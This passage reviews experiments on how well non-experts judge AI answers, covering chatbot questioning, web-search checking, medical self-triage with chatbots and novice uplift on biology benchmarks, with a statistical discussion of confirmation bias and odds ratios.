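Recchia and colleagues designed their 192-person experiment on law, medicine and Lojban so that people would gain little from this strategy. They drew the questions from a pool of 48 in each of the four fields, and the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, answered exactly 36 of the 48 correctly in each field.

For each question, participants first gave a probability for each of the two answers. They then talked to the chatbot for as long as they liked and gave new probabilities. In a tutorial, the researchers had taught them the earlier participants' tactics, including true-or-false questions and resets. Participants had no web access and typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

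The experiment departs from the ideal design. The Lojban questions asked which of two sentences was grammatical, and a computer program, not a specialist, produced both by generating a sentence and scrambling its words. The researchers had also planned to exclude people with professional experience in law or medicine, or any experience of Lojban, but dropped this rule when too few of the people they had screened took part. Without help, participants still answered only 55% of the two-option questions correctly, so few of them can have known many answers.

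Participants scored 71% with the chatbot, 4 percentage points less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers, and the difference was statistically significant. They answered correctly on 72 questions that the AI got wrong, which added 9 points compared with copying. But they gave wrong answers to about 103 of the 576 questions that the AI got right, which took away 13 points.

Participants knew only about 10% of the answers, but they could have used that knowledge better. Someone who answered those questions themselves and copied the AI on the rest would have scored about 77.5%.

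Participants in the first experiment beat their AI, and those in the later experiment did not. One reason is that the first group knew about four times as large a share of the answers. Their AI was also weaker, giving only 1.3 right answers for every wrong one, compared with three in the later experiment, so doubting it did less harm. They also had 100 questions with feedback to learn when to trust the assistant, while the later participants had four questions.

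### Inside the 72 conversations

With the participants' notes to help them, Recchia and colleagues worked out what had happened in each of the 72 conversations.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Participant drew contradictions out of the AI, pieced its replies together to reach the right answer, or both | 40 |
| AI supported the right answer in the conversation and did not clearly contradict itself later | 20 |
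| Participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| Participant seems to have entered the opposite of the intended answer | 4 |
| Participant already knew the answer | 1 |
| Participant broke the rules and used an outside source | 1 |

Only the 40 conversations in the first row show people getting past an AI error by their own effort. They make up 21% of the cases in which the AI's direct answer was wrong and account for about 5 of the 9 points that participants gained. Even some of these may be partly due to luck. A participant who finds the AI contradicting itself learns that it is unreliable on that question, but may still have to guess between the two answers. Recchia and colleagues note that contradictions generally left people with low confidence in the AI's answer.

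The researchers did not sort the roughly 103 losses in the same way. Some may have come from participants who accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot rather than distrusting a right one. The chatbot's replies varied between conversations, and if it switched to the right answer in 20 of the conversations above, it may have switched to the wrong one in some of these. The formula may therefore count some deference to the chatbot as under-reliance.

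The experimenters also tested whether a participant's way of questioning would work on new questions. They gave GPT-3.5 one of the participant's conversations and told it to imitate that person's approach on 72 further questions, where its normal score was 75%. None of the 192 participants' approaches raised the score by the ten points needed for a bonus. The best score, 84.9%, came from a participant who had held particularly long conversations. Recchia and colleagues think the length mattered more than the skill of the questions, since it gave the model more room to revise its answers. Luck probably also contributed, because this was the highest of 192 scores.

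### Reading arguments for both answers

Before the conversation, half of the participants could also read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers. At least one of the arguments had to be flawed, so these participants began with a reason to doubt the AI and a case for the answer it did not favour.

These participants scored 73%, against 69% for those who had only the conversation. The difference was too small to count as an overall benefit in the researchers' planned tests. On the questions where the AI's direct answer was wrong, however, people who had seen both arguments did clearly better. The researchers chose this exploratory analysis after collecting the data, so it needs repeating.

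A clear benefit on the questions the AI got wrong could barely change the overall score, because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of all questions. If nothing else changes, an overall gain of four points requires a gain of about 16 points on that quarter. The arguments didn't seem to lower accuracy when the AI was right, although people who read them moved less towards the AI's answer in general. With a more accurate AI that was wrong on one question in twenty, the same 16-point gain would add less than one point to the overall score.

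Even with the arguments, participants did no better than they would have by copying. Recchia and colleagues caution that these results apply only to simple methods and provide little evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general.

### Right answers that never reach the user

A larger experiment shows how often a chatbot fails to give users the answer it gives researchers who question it directly. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recruited 650 people in the United States for their main study and gave them MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral judgement. Participants answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta. The questions are easier than those this field studies, and some are at elementary-school level. Participants had no web access, and the researchers repeatedly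 asked them not to use outside tools.

AI-alone accuracy is based on asking each model each of the 396 questions 50 times, with all the answer options. The "together" columns below show people who could consult the chatbot immediately. Those who had to attempt the question first scored about the same with GPT-4o and slightly higher with Llama.

| Subject | People alone (GPT-4o group) | GPT-4o alone | Together | People alone (Llama group) | Llama alone | Together |
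|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 99% | 92% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| High-school mathematics | 41% | 85% | 70% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 73% | 52% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

In mathematics and physics, people with GPT-4o did much better than people alone but scored 7 to 21 points lower than GPT-4o alone. People with Llama, the weaker model, scored about as well as Llama alone or better. The gap between the models was therefore smaller when people used them. GPT-4o led Llama by an average of 25 points when the models worked alone, but people using GPT-4o led people using Llama by only 5 to 9 points.

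These comparisons depend heavily on how the researchers question the AI. When they made GPT-4o reply with a single letter, as many standard tests do, it scored about 50% on high-school mathematics instead of 85%. The 70% that people achieved with its help would have looked like complementarity against that lower figure. Bowman and colleagues first scored their AI on the letter it rated most likely, so the resulting 57.2% may also understate what it could do when it could explain its reasoning. The 65.6% it scored when it reasoned in writing is the safer comparison.

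Chang and colleagues then looked at conversations in which a participant got a question wrong even though the model had answered it correctly in all 50 direct trials. There were more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, and it gave the right answer in only 36% of them. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. So in nearly two thirds of these failures, the participant never received a correct answer that they could have rejected. With Llama, the share was 77%.

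The first message often caused the failure. In 69% of the failed GPT-4o conversations, participants did not closely restate the question in their first message. Many asked a related but different question, or left out a number the problem depended on. GPT-4o also classified these messages, so the exact shares may be inaccurate.

Some of the loss comes from the experiment's design. The researchers disabled copying and pasting of the question, partly to keep people from using outside tools and partly because people outside the laboratory usually don't have their question written down. With pasting allowed, participants could have given the AI the same text that the researchers did. The loss is therefore a poor guide to supervision tasks in which the AI has the full question, but a better guide to everyday use, where the AI receives only what the user thinks to mention.

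Conversation sometimes helped the AI as well. On questions the models almost never got right alone, some participants reached the correct answer, and in nearly half of those conversations the AI had supplied it. When participants answered a question first by themselves and then with a chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones.

### Laypeople with doctors' cases

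In ordinary medical advice from an AI, the patient has to supply the facts that the AI's medical knowledge is applied to. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom managed this exchange. Three doctors wrote ten cases about common conditions, such as gallstones or a burst blood vessel near the brain. Participants read a case as if it were happening to them, chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. The three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four other doctors had listed the conditions that could explain it.

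The researchers assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it replies) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. This control group had web access, unlike those in the other experiments in this section. The cases were not meant to be search-resistant.

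| | AI alone | People with AI | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% on average | 34.5% at most | Higher than with AI |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% on average | 44.2% at most | About the same as with AI |

The control group, which used the ordinary web, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using a chatbot. Yet the models could identify the conditions almost every time when given the full text.

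That contrast overstates the loss somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers were more likely to be correct. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while an AI that answers directly can easily name several. The level of care is a fairer comparison because every answer had to be one of five options. On that measure, the loss was about 12 points or more on average.

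GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of its direct answers but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants, which suggests that it often lacked details it needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant began with only part of the relevant information, and in seven of those, the participant supplied more later. One person whose case described gallstones never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

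Two participants given the burst blood vessel case each described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues give this as an example of inconsistent replies, but only one participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which may partly explain the different advice.

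More correct answers were lost between the chatbots' replies and the participants' final answers. The chatbots named a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of conversations, but at most about a third of final answers included one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants then named, 39% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. In terms of the decomposition, much of the low accuracy came from people who had been shown a correct answer but could not tell it from the wrong ones.

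These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues doubt that knowledge alone will close the gap. Doctors ask questions because patients don't know which symptoms matter. A chatbot that relies on patients to volunteer their symptoms will miss some, however much medical knowledge it has.

Using a second language model to play the user, as Zhou and colleagues did in their main experiment, may be a cheaper way to study these failures, but simulated users can behave differently from real people. When Bean and colleagues tried this with the same ten cases, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their results on a given case did not predict how real people would do on it. Chang and colleagues had a similar problem with simulated users, which rarely made human mistakes.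 Further training on real conversations brought the simulated users' results closer to real people's, with a correlation of about 0.64 across questions, where 1 would be a perfect match.

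## Checking an AI's answer by searching the web

Someone who can only use a chatbot has no evidence beyond its answers. With a web browser, she can compare those answers with independent sources. Recchia and colleagues tested whether this helps in their main experiment. They paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to check GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions. These were the disguised legal and surgical questions and the new Lojban items described earlier, with twelve each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation.

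The freelancers had more time and more reason to try hard than the participants in the earlier chatbot experiment. They worked over several weeks, earned $17.50 per question, and had all completed a short trial version of the task first.

### One question, step by step

A participant read the question and set a slider to show how probable she thought each answer was. She then read GPT-4's answer, with its reasoning written out, and set the slider again. She knew GPT-4's answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They were right on 36 of the 48 questions. Next she researched the question on the web for about 20 minutes, recording her screen, and gave a final probability. She was not allowed to use ChatGPT or similar tools.

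Everyone saw the same fixed text from GPT-4, so the AI could not switch sides during a conversation the way the chatbot in the earlier experiment sometimes did. In this set-up, which researchers call open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it chose and a person judges whether to accept it.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written about its own answer. The researchers told GPT-4 that the answer might be wrong and asked for questions that a web search could settle. GPT-4 marked each question as high, medium or low priority.

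One example is the Lojban item about crying at a funeral, where the choice was between *klaku* and *krixa*. GPT-4 went through the sentence phrase by phrase, translated *klaku* as "cry" and *krixa* as "scream", and chose *klaku*. Its two high-priority research questions were about the exact meanings of these words. The two medium-priority questions were whether the opening words mean "At the funeral, I" and whether the surrounding construction means "can only". The low-priority questions were about other possible translations and nuances of the language.

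Only the two high-priority questions could show which option was correct. The medium-priority questions are about phrases that appear in both options, so answering them could not help a participant choose between the two. A participant who worked through the whole list could spend much of her 20 minutes checking facts that did not affect the choice.

Even when a dictionary settles a question, a non-expert may not realise it. One participant's search brought up the dictionary entry for *krixa*, but the participant kept working, and the researchers' log of the screen recording contains more than 220 further entries. Answers to the legal and surgical questions are harder to check, because a participant has to find the right rule and then judge whether it applies to the case described.

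### Accuracy with and without the research questions

The researchers ran the experiment in two waves. Copying GPT-4's answers would have given every participant 75%.

| | With research questions | Without research questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 106 participants | 73% | 74% |
| First wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% |
| Second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment was large enough that a benefit of more than about one percentage point is unlikely. People with the research questions did significantly worse in the first wave, by about one question in 48, but there was no significant difference in the second wave.

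Recchia and colleagues changed several things between the waves. First-wave participants who finished early had to spend the remaining time checking further claims in the AI's answer. Second-wave participants could stop early or continue past 20 minutes, and they earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Any of these changes could have removed the disadvantage. Chance could also have removed it, because the second wave was small and the difference between the two waves' results is not clearly larger than random variation.

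The participants' scores were also unusually close together. In the group without research questions, the standard deviation was 4 percentage points. Chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points if all 48 questions had been equally hard and people had answered them independently. The narrower spread suggests that participants tended to get the same questions right, as they would if they mostly followed the same AI.

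Of the 116 participants, including ten who worked without AI, 16 reported professional experience or advanced study in medicine and ten reported it in law. These participants had relevant expertise on some questions, which departs from the ideal design. The researchers found no clear sign that this background affected the results. At least one participant delegated the work to someone else, which the rules allowed.

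### Ten people without the AI

The ten people who had only web search averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, but the web-search group's scores varied far more. Two of the ten got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106. Two others got only 24 and 28 right, fewer than 98% of the 106 did.

Ten people are too few to show whether the AI's answers helped on average. Their results are compatible with the AI having helped or hurt substantially. The researchers also added this group outside their original plan and did not assign people to it at random, so its members may have differed from the other participants in skill or motivation.

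But the two best scores show that a capable searcher could find the answers to nearly 90% of these questions on the web. They also raise the possibility that seeing the AI's answer holds good researchers back while helping weak ones, which would pull everyone's score towards 75%. If the AI made no difference and the ten were typical, the chance that the top two scorers among the 116 would both be from the ten is less than 1%. That figure is only suggestive, because the pattern was noticed after the results were in, and nobody knows how those two people would have scored if they had seen GPT-4's answers.

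The researchers tried to pass on the two top scorers' skill by training a newer model, GPT-4o, on 72 records of those scorers' research. The model then wrote imagined research of the same kind for new questions. GPT-4o did no better with this material than when the researchers asked it for the answers directly.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), a larger comparison, also found no advantage in adding an AI's explanations to search results. In it, 80 crowdworkers judged whether factual claims were true. Those who read only the explanations were about as accurate as those who used only search results, and faster, but they relied too heavily on explanations that were wrong.

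### Growing surer of wrong answers

In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer after researching a question than they had been just before, even when that answer was wrong. This happened with and without the research questions, and in the second wave, when participants lost money for being wrong.

The research was of some use, since participants' odds on the AI's answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. Across all the questions, people without the research questions roughly doubled their odds on the correct answer during the research stage. But GPT-4 was right three times out of four, so someone who trusted it more after every search would also have seemed to improve.

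Recchia and colleagues attribute participants' growing confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that participants confirmed one of the claims in the AI's answer and took this as support for its conclusion. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and those are the easiest to confirm.

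In the Lojban example, suppose a participant starts out 75% sure of the AI's choice, which is odds of 3 to 1. She confirms three of its statements about phrases that appear in both options. If she multiplies her odds by 1.5 each time, she ends at about 10 to 1, or 91%, without having learned anything that distinguishes one option from the other. (The confirmed statements do suggest that the AI knows some Lojban, which would justify a small increase.)

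Notes that Recchia and colleagues collected from participants give some support to this account. A common theme was that finding nothing to contradict the AI made people surer of it. One participant, who had found nothing that disputed a wrong answer, wrote, "I really could have answered that the answer is 100% A." Another checked the AI's answer against each research question and found that everything matched.

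A search that finds no contradiction supports an answer only to the extent that it would have exposed an error. Suppose a 20-minute search exposes one in five wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who is 75% confident in an answer and finds nothing against it should then be 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or about 79%, confident. Being 100% confident would make sense only if the search would have caught every error.

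So it can be reasonable to become surer of a particular answer that turns out to be wrong. It should not happen on average, though. Let *e* be whatever the research turns up. By Bayes' rule, a person should multiply her odds on the AI's answer by

*P*(*e* if the AI is right) / *P*(*e* if the AI is wrong)

Averaged over cases where the AI is wrong, this ratio is at most 1. The average of its logarithm is therefore at most zero, because the average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Someone who weighs evidence correctly should therefore not, on average, raise her log odds on the AI's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log odds and found that the average rose.

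This means that participants misjudged something, but not necessarily how much weight a confirmed claim deserves. Some may have given too little weight to the AI's track record when they first read its answer, then relied on it when their research didn't settle the question. One participant who could not understand a legal question leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". Such deference would raise confidence even if the search had turned up nothing.

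Other participants may have sensibly weighed the pages they found without realising they were misleading. GPT-4 learned from web text, so a page that states a general rule but omits the relevant exception could have both caused an error in GPT-4's answer and misled the person checking that answer.

### What searching does in other experiments

Recchia and colleagues had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without searching, so they cannot say how much of the rise came from searching. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues included such a group in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023). They asked Americans to judge recent news articles and encouraged a random half to search online first. Searching raised the share of false or misleading articles that people rated as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about a fifth.

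In a second experiment, the same people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed to false. In a later experiment, software recorded people's search results, and those who saw results from unreliable sites were more likely to believe false stories. Dubious news sites often repeat each other's stories, so a search can return what looks like independent confirmation. This is probably less of a problem for surgery or contract law, where good sources are plentiful, but a reliable page can still mislead by leaving out an exception the reader doesn't know about.

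People's choice of search terms can also narrow what they find. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people's search terms tended to lean towards their existing beliefs, though the correlations were modest. They also randomly assigned people to search for phrases such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", and the two groups came away with different opinions. When people chose their own terms to research a food or drink, only about one in ten said they were trying to confirm what they already believed.

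When Leung and Urminsky altered a search engine and a chatbot to return broader results, people changed their beliefs more readily. This suggests that much of the problem lay in what the search returned, because people took in contrary evidence when they saw it. Someone who has just read GPT-4's argument might likewise search for the legal rule it mentions and never see the one that matters.

Searching can also make people more skeptical of false claims. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching the internet, with the average rating falling from 2.2 to 1.9. The topic alone can't explain the difference, because Aslett and colleagues found that searching increased belief in false articles about COVID-19, as it usually did. A more likely reason is that these viewers already doubted the videos, and searching may tend to strengthen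 whatever people already think.

Links to specific sources may work better than an open search. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people prepared AI answers to factual questions, independently varying whether each answer was right, had an explanation and had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. One question in the team's preliminary study was whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. A layperson can settle that with the right page, but often can't settle a question about evidence law that way.

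### Why the research questions did not help

Recchia and colleagues suggest that the research questions failed to improve accuracy partly because many of them were poor. For each of the twelve questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly, a specialist judged which of the six research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. Every set had at least one such question, but on average only 39% of the questions qualified.

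GPT-4's priority labels were somewhat useful, as the specialists approved of about half of the high-priority questions and about a fifth of the others. The share of useful questions also varied by subject, from ten of 18 in surgery to four of 18 in Lojban.

The list may also have distracted people from their own line of thought, or led them to follow the list mechanically. And 20 minutes may be too short to research an unfamiliar field, although few second-wave participants chose to continue longer.

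These explanations fit another result. Compared with the other group, people with the research questions moved less towards the AI's answer when it was right, but just as much when it was wrong. The questions seem to have made them doubt right answers without helping them recognise wrong ones. But neither poor questions nor a distracting list can explain why people who never saw the questions also grew surer of wrong answers.

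The kind of help may matter too. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against a document. A tool that retrieved relevant passages let them work faster than reading the full document did, with similar accuracy. When an AI explained whether the document supported the answer, people also worked quickly but trusted the explanation too much and made more mistakes. GPT-4's research questions fell between these two kinds of help, since they pointed people towards evidence but relied on the AI's own view of where it might be wrong.

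In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while working with a chatbot, yet over-reliance persisted. Some people fact-checked the chatbot's answers by asking the same chatbot.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Recchia and colleagues' design cannot separate these explanations, because everyone in the main experiment saw the AI's answer first, chose their own searches and had about the same amount of time. A follow-up could vary these conditions one at a time.

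| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| People give weight to irrelevant confirmations | Hand out fixed pages, some of which support only claims that fit both options | Confidence in the AI's answer rises after people read those pages |
| The AI's answer narrows the search | Show the answer before the research or only afterwards | People who see it first search more narrowly and catch fewer errors |
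| Web pages mislead people and AI alike | Withhold the AI's answer altogether | People still drift towards the AI's wrong answers |
| People fall back on the AI's track record | Replace the research with 20 minutes of unrelated work | Confidence rises anyway |
| The research questions are poor | Use questions by specialists or by the AI | Only the specialists' questions raise accuracy |
| The list is a distraction | Give two or six questions of equal quality | People with the shorter list do better |
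| Time is too short | Allow 20 minutes or an hour | People with an hour catch more errors |

The existing answers from the ten people who worked without AI could roughly test whether web pages mislead people and AI alike. If they chose GPT-4's wrong answer more than half the time on the twelve questions it missed, the pages they found were probably misleading.

A follow-up would also need more questions that the AI gets wrong. The rise in confidence in wrong answers was measured on the same twelve questions for all 106 participants, so a few unusually misleading questions could account for much of it. In the researchers' statistical model, the questions differed from one another about three times as much as the participants did, so adding questions would help resolve this more than adding participants would.

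## Long access to several frontier models

In the experiments described so far, people usually had one AI model and no more than about 20 minutes per question. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices several of the strongest models of mid-2025 and at least an hour and a half per question. The gain over web search was proportionally larger than in any earlier experiment, but the novices still usually scored lower than the models alone.

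The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Forty-seven had science or engineering backgrounds and typically did one long coding task each. The other ten answered the short-answer questions over two months, and their results are the most relevant to how non-experts use AI to answer specialists' questions.

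### Ten people, alternating conditions

Most of the ten had studied subjects such as English, film, communications or psychology, and two had studied computing. They were classed as novices based on their own descriptions of their backgrounds. One participant's notes mention past laboratory work, so the label may not fit everyone equally well.

Each person alternated between using the web alone and using the web with AI. In the web-only condition, they had to use Google's plain "Web" results to avoid seeing its AI summaries. When AI was allowed, they could use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models. Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through. Once an hour, they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a long report. Since everyone worked under both conditions, differences in ability between people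 largely cancel out.

Participants had up to 90 minutes for most questions and four hours for those from Humanity's Last Exam. Every half hour they recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

The researchers logged all AI use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They paid most of these participants by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but also little reason to keep working on a hard question.

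In three of the question sets, each question lists several statements, and participants score only if they mark all the true ones and none of the false ones. Picking a combination at random would succeed about 7% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten.

### Scores with the web, with AI and from experts

| Question set (number of questions) | Novices, web only | Novices, web and AI | AI alone | Experts, no AI |
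|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (60) | 5.1% | 27.7% | – | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (40) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (40) | – | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench (28) | – | 42.2% | 60.5% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (18) | – | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) | – |

(A dash marks a score that Zhang and colleagues do not state in their text.)

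The web-only scores show that the first two question sets resist search. Novices with web access and up to 90 minutes answered about 5% of the Virology Capabilities Test questions correctly, close to the score expected from guessing.

The all-or-nothing scoring makes the gap between the conditions look wider than the gap in what people knew. If every question has five statements and a person judges each one independently, the 5.1% score of novices without AI corresponds to judging about 55% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The 27.7% score of novices with AI corresponds to about 77%, and the experts' 22.2% to about 74%. So the AI took novices from near chance to roughly the experts' level on each statement, a smaller improvement than the fivefold rise in their score suggests. Novices with AI also did better on a second measure, the number of statements a person would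 have to add or remove to correct their answer, at every checkpoint on all three question sets in this format.

Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four sets with an expert score, the exception being the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. However, experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, at most a third of the novices' time, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Extra time alone can't explain the assisted novices' scores, because novices without AI had just as long and their scores barely moved between checkpoints. But experts can make better use of a long search than novices can, so another hour might have raised the experts' scores.

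The experts may also have answered different questions from the novices. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model, the expert score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test comes from subsets matched to each expert's specialty. Questions could not be matched this way for the novices, who had no specialty.

Chance could also explain the differences between novices with AI and experts. Two people worked on each of the 60 virology questions. Even if all 120 answers had come from people using AI, the margin of error on the novices' 27.7% score would be about eight points either way, which is more than their 5.5-point lead over the experts. Under the same generous assumption, their lead on the pathogen test and their deficit on the molecular biology test are also within the margin of error. Their advantage over web-only novices is far too large for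 chance to explain, at 23 and 31 points on the two question sets with scores for both groups.

### What "4.16 times" measures

Zhang and colleagues summarise the gain across all the tasks by describing novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate". Most readers would take this to mean that they got 4.16 times as many questions right. The number is in fact an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

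odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with the web only (*p*₀) and a little over 17% with AI as well (*p*₁), so people with AI got roughly three and a half times as many answers right. An accuracy of 5% gives odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives 0.219, which converts back to a probability of 0.219 / 1.219, or about 18%. This is slightly too high because 5% is rounded, and starting from 4.8% gives 17.3%.

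The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87. From a baseline accuracy of 5%, this implies accuracy with AI of about 12% to 27%.

The misreading causes little error here because both accuracies are low. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* explains that the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two probabilities when an outcome is rare, below about 10%, but can be much higher when the outcome is common. In its example, 85% of patients survive on a drug and 70% on a placebo. The odds ratio is 2.4, but patients on the drug are only 1.2 times as likely to survive. If web-only novices had been right half the time, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant a rise to 81%, or 1.6 times as many correct answers.

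Zhang and colleagues also use "times" to mean a simple ratio when they describe the score with AI on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (41.3%) as nearly four times the web-only score (10.4%). As an odds ratio, that gain would be about 6.1. The two figures near four measure different things, so they don't confirm each other.

### Why the AI alone usually did better

On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, participants with AI scored 25.3%, while the AI alone scored 49.2%. Participants therefore correctly answered at most about half of the questions the AI gets right on its own, and that assumes they got none right that the AI gets wrong. On LAB-Bench, the maximum is about 70%.

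Some of the loss may have come from how participants worded their questions. When the researchers tested the models directly, they told the models to find every correct statement. Participants could easily leave that instruction out. In their notes, one complained that the AI looked for the best matches rather than all the possible answers, and another thought that Claude had missed that more than one answer could be right. A third asked for a description of a procedure and then compared the answer options with it, which left the final judgement about each option to a non-expert. *ChatBench* showed a similar loss on easier questions when people didn't give the model the full problem.

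Participants with several models also had to decide which one to believe. The notes describe one case in which Claude accepted an option, Gemini rejected it with reasons, and the participant did outside research to settle the matter. The best model's score is a demanding standard because the experimenters can identify that model only after marking the answers. A participant who copied a model chosen at random could expect to get the models' average score. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the only question set in this format with a stated model average, participants scored 41.3% and the average model scored 41.1%.

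The question format also makes it expensive to overrule the AI. In terms of the earlier formula, let *p* be 0.49, and suppose that a participant who departs from a wrong AI answer reaches the right one 5% of the time, about as often as web-only novices did in virology. To beat the AI, she then needs

0.51 × 0.05 > 0.49 × (1 − *a*)

which means keeping about 95% of the AI's correct answers. With two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer automatically lands on the right one. With five statements there are 31 possible combinations, so knowing that the AI is wrong is only a start. The exception is an AI answer that is off by a single statement, if the participant can tell which one.

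Zhang and colleagues suspect that under-reliance explains part of the gap. That is plausible, but participants may also have trusted the wrong model, or asked incomplete questions and so never received the AI's best answer. The overall scores can't separate these causes.

Non-experts now stand to lose more accuracy by second-guessing the AI on these questions, because newer models answer more of them correctly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the Beam model a score of 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, tied for third among 13 models. That is nearly twice the score of novices who could consult several models in 2025.

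### The exception on Humanity's Last Exam

People with AI clearly outscored the best model only on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of very hard academic questions described earlier. They scored 27.8%, while the best model scored 21.1% and the average model 10.7%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with an AI is especially valuable on less structured, open-ended questions.

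The evidence for that is thin. There were only 18 questions, with one participant on each, and 27.8% corresponds to five correct answers. The best model's score is equivalent to 3.8 correct answers, so the lead is about one question. Someone whose true accuracy was the best model's 21.1% would get five or more of the 18 right about a third of the time. The lead over the average model is less likely to be due to chance, since someone with that model's accuracy of 10.7% would do that well only about 4% of the time. The questions also may not have been very open-ended. The researchers' overview of the question sets lists them as single-choice, and a participant's notes refer to the answer choices.

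The comparison was also uneven because the researchers prompted each model once, while participants had up to four hours, a search engine and Deep Research. The models' scores are similar to those in Google DeepMind's *Enhanced reasoning*, which lists 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20.3% for o3 on the exam without tools. AI systems of the same period did better with tools. *SciMaster* (2025) reports 26.9% for Gemini Deep Research, which participants could use. Someone who copied its answer to every question might have scored about as well as the participants did.

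*SciMaster* also shows that an AI system can improve its score through long, repeated work without a person. Its system answered each question using tools, criticised and rewrote its answers, and chose among them. Tools added 3.4 points, criticism and rewriting added another 9.5, and the final selection brought the score to 32.1%. The extra points that participants gained over a single prompt may have come from this kind of additional work, which does not require a person.

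Leaked questions are another possible explanation. A few participants found that questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench were online in full, so the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. Fewer LAB-Bench questions had leaked, and there they asked participants not to look at the answers. There is no sign that anyone did, but one answer taken from the web would raise a score on an 18-question set by 5.6 points, which is most of the lead over the best model.

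Whatever the cause, the result dates from when the best models got about four in five of these questions wrong. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports 48.4% accuracy without tools for a later model, so a layperson would have fewer mistakes to correct.

### Verification, deference and time

Zhang and colleagues report that 83.1% of participants tried to verify the AI's output and 51.9% expressed doubt about which model to trust. They also found that 80.5% asked for a direct answer and 93.5% used the AI to look up facts or sources. These percentages include both the ten people who answered short questions and the 47 who did coding tasks.

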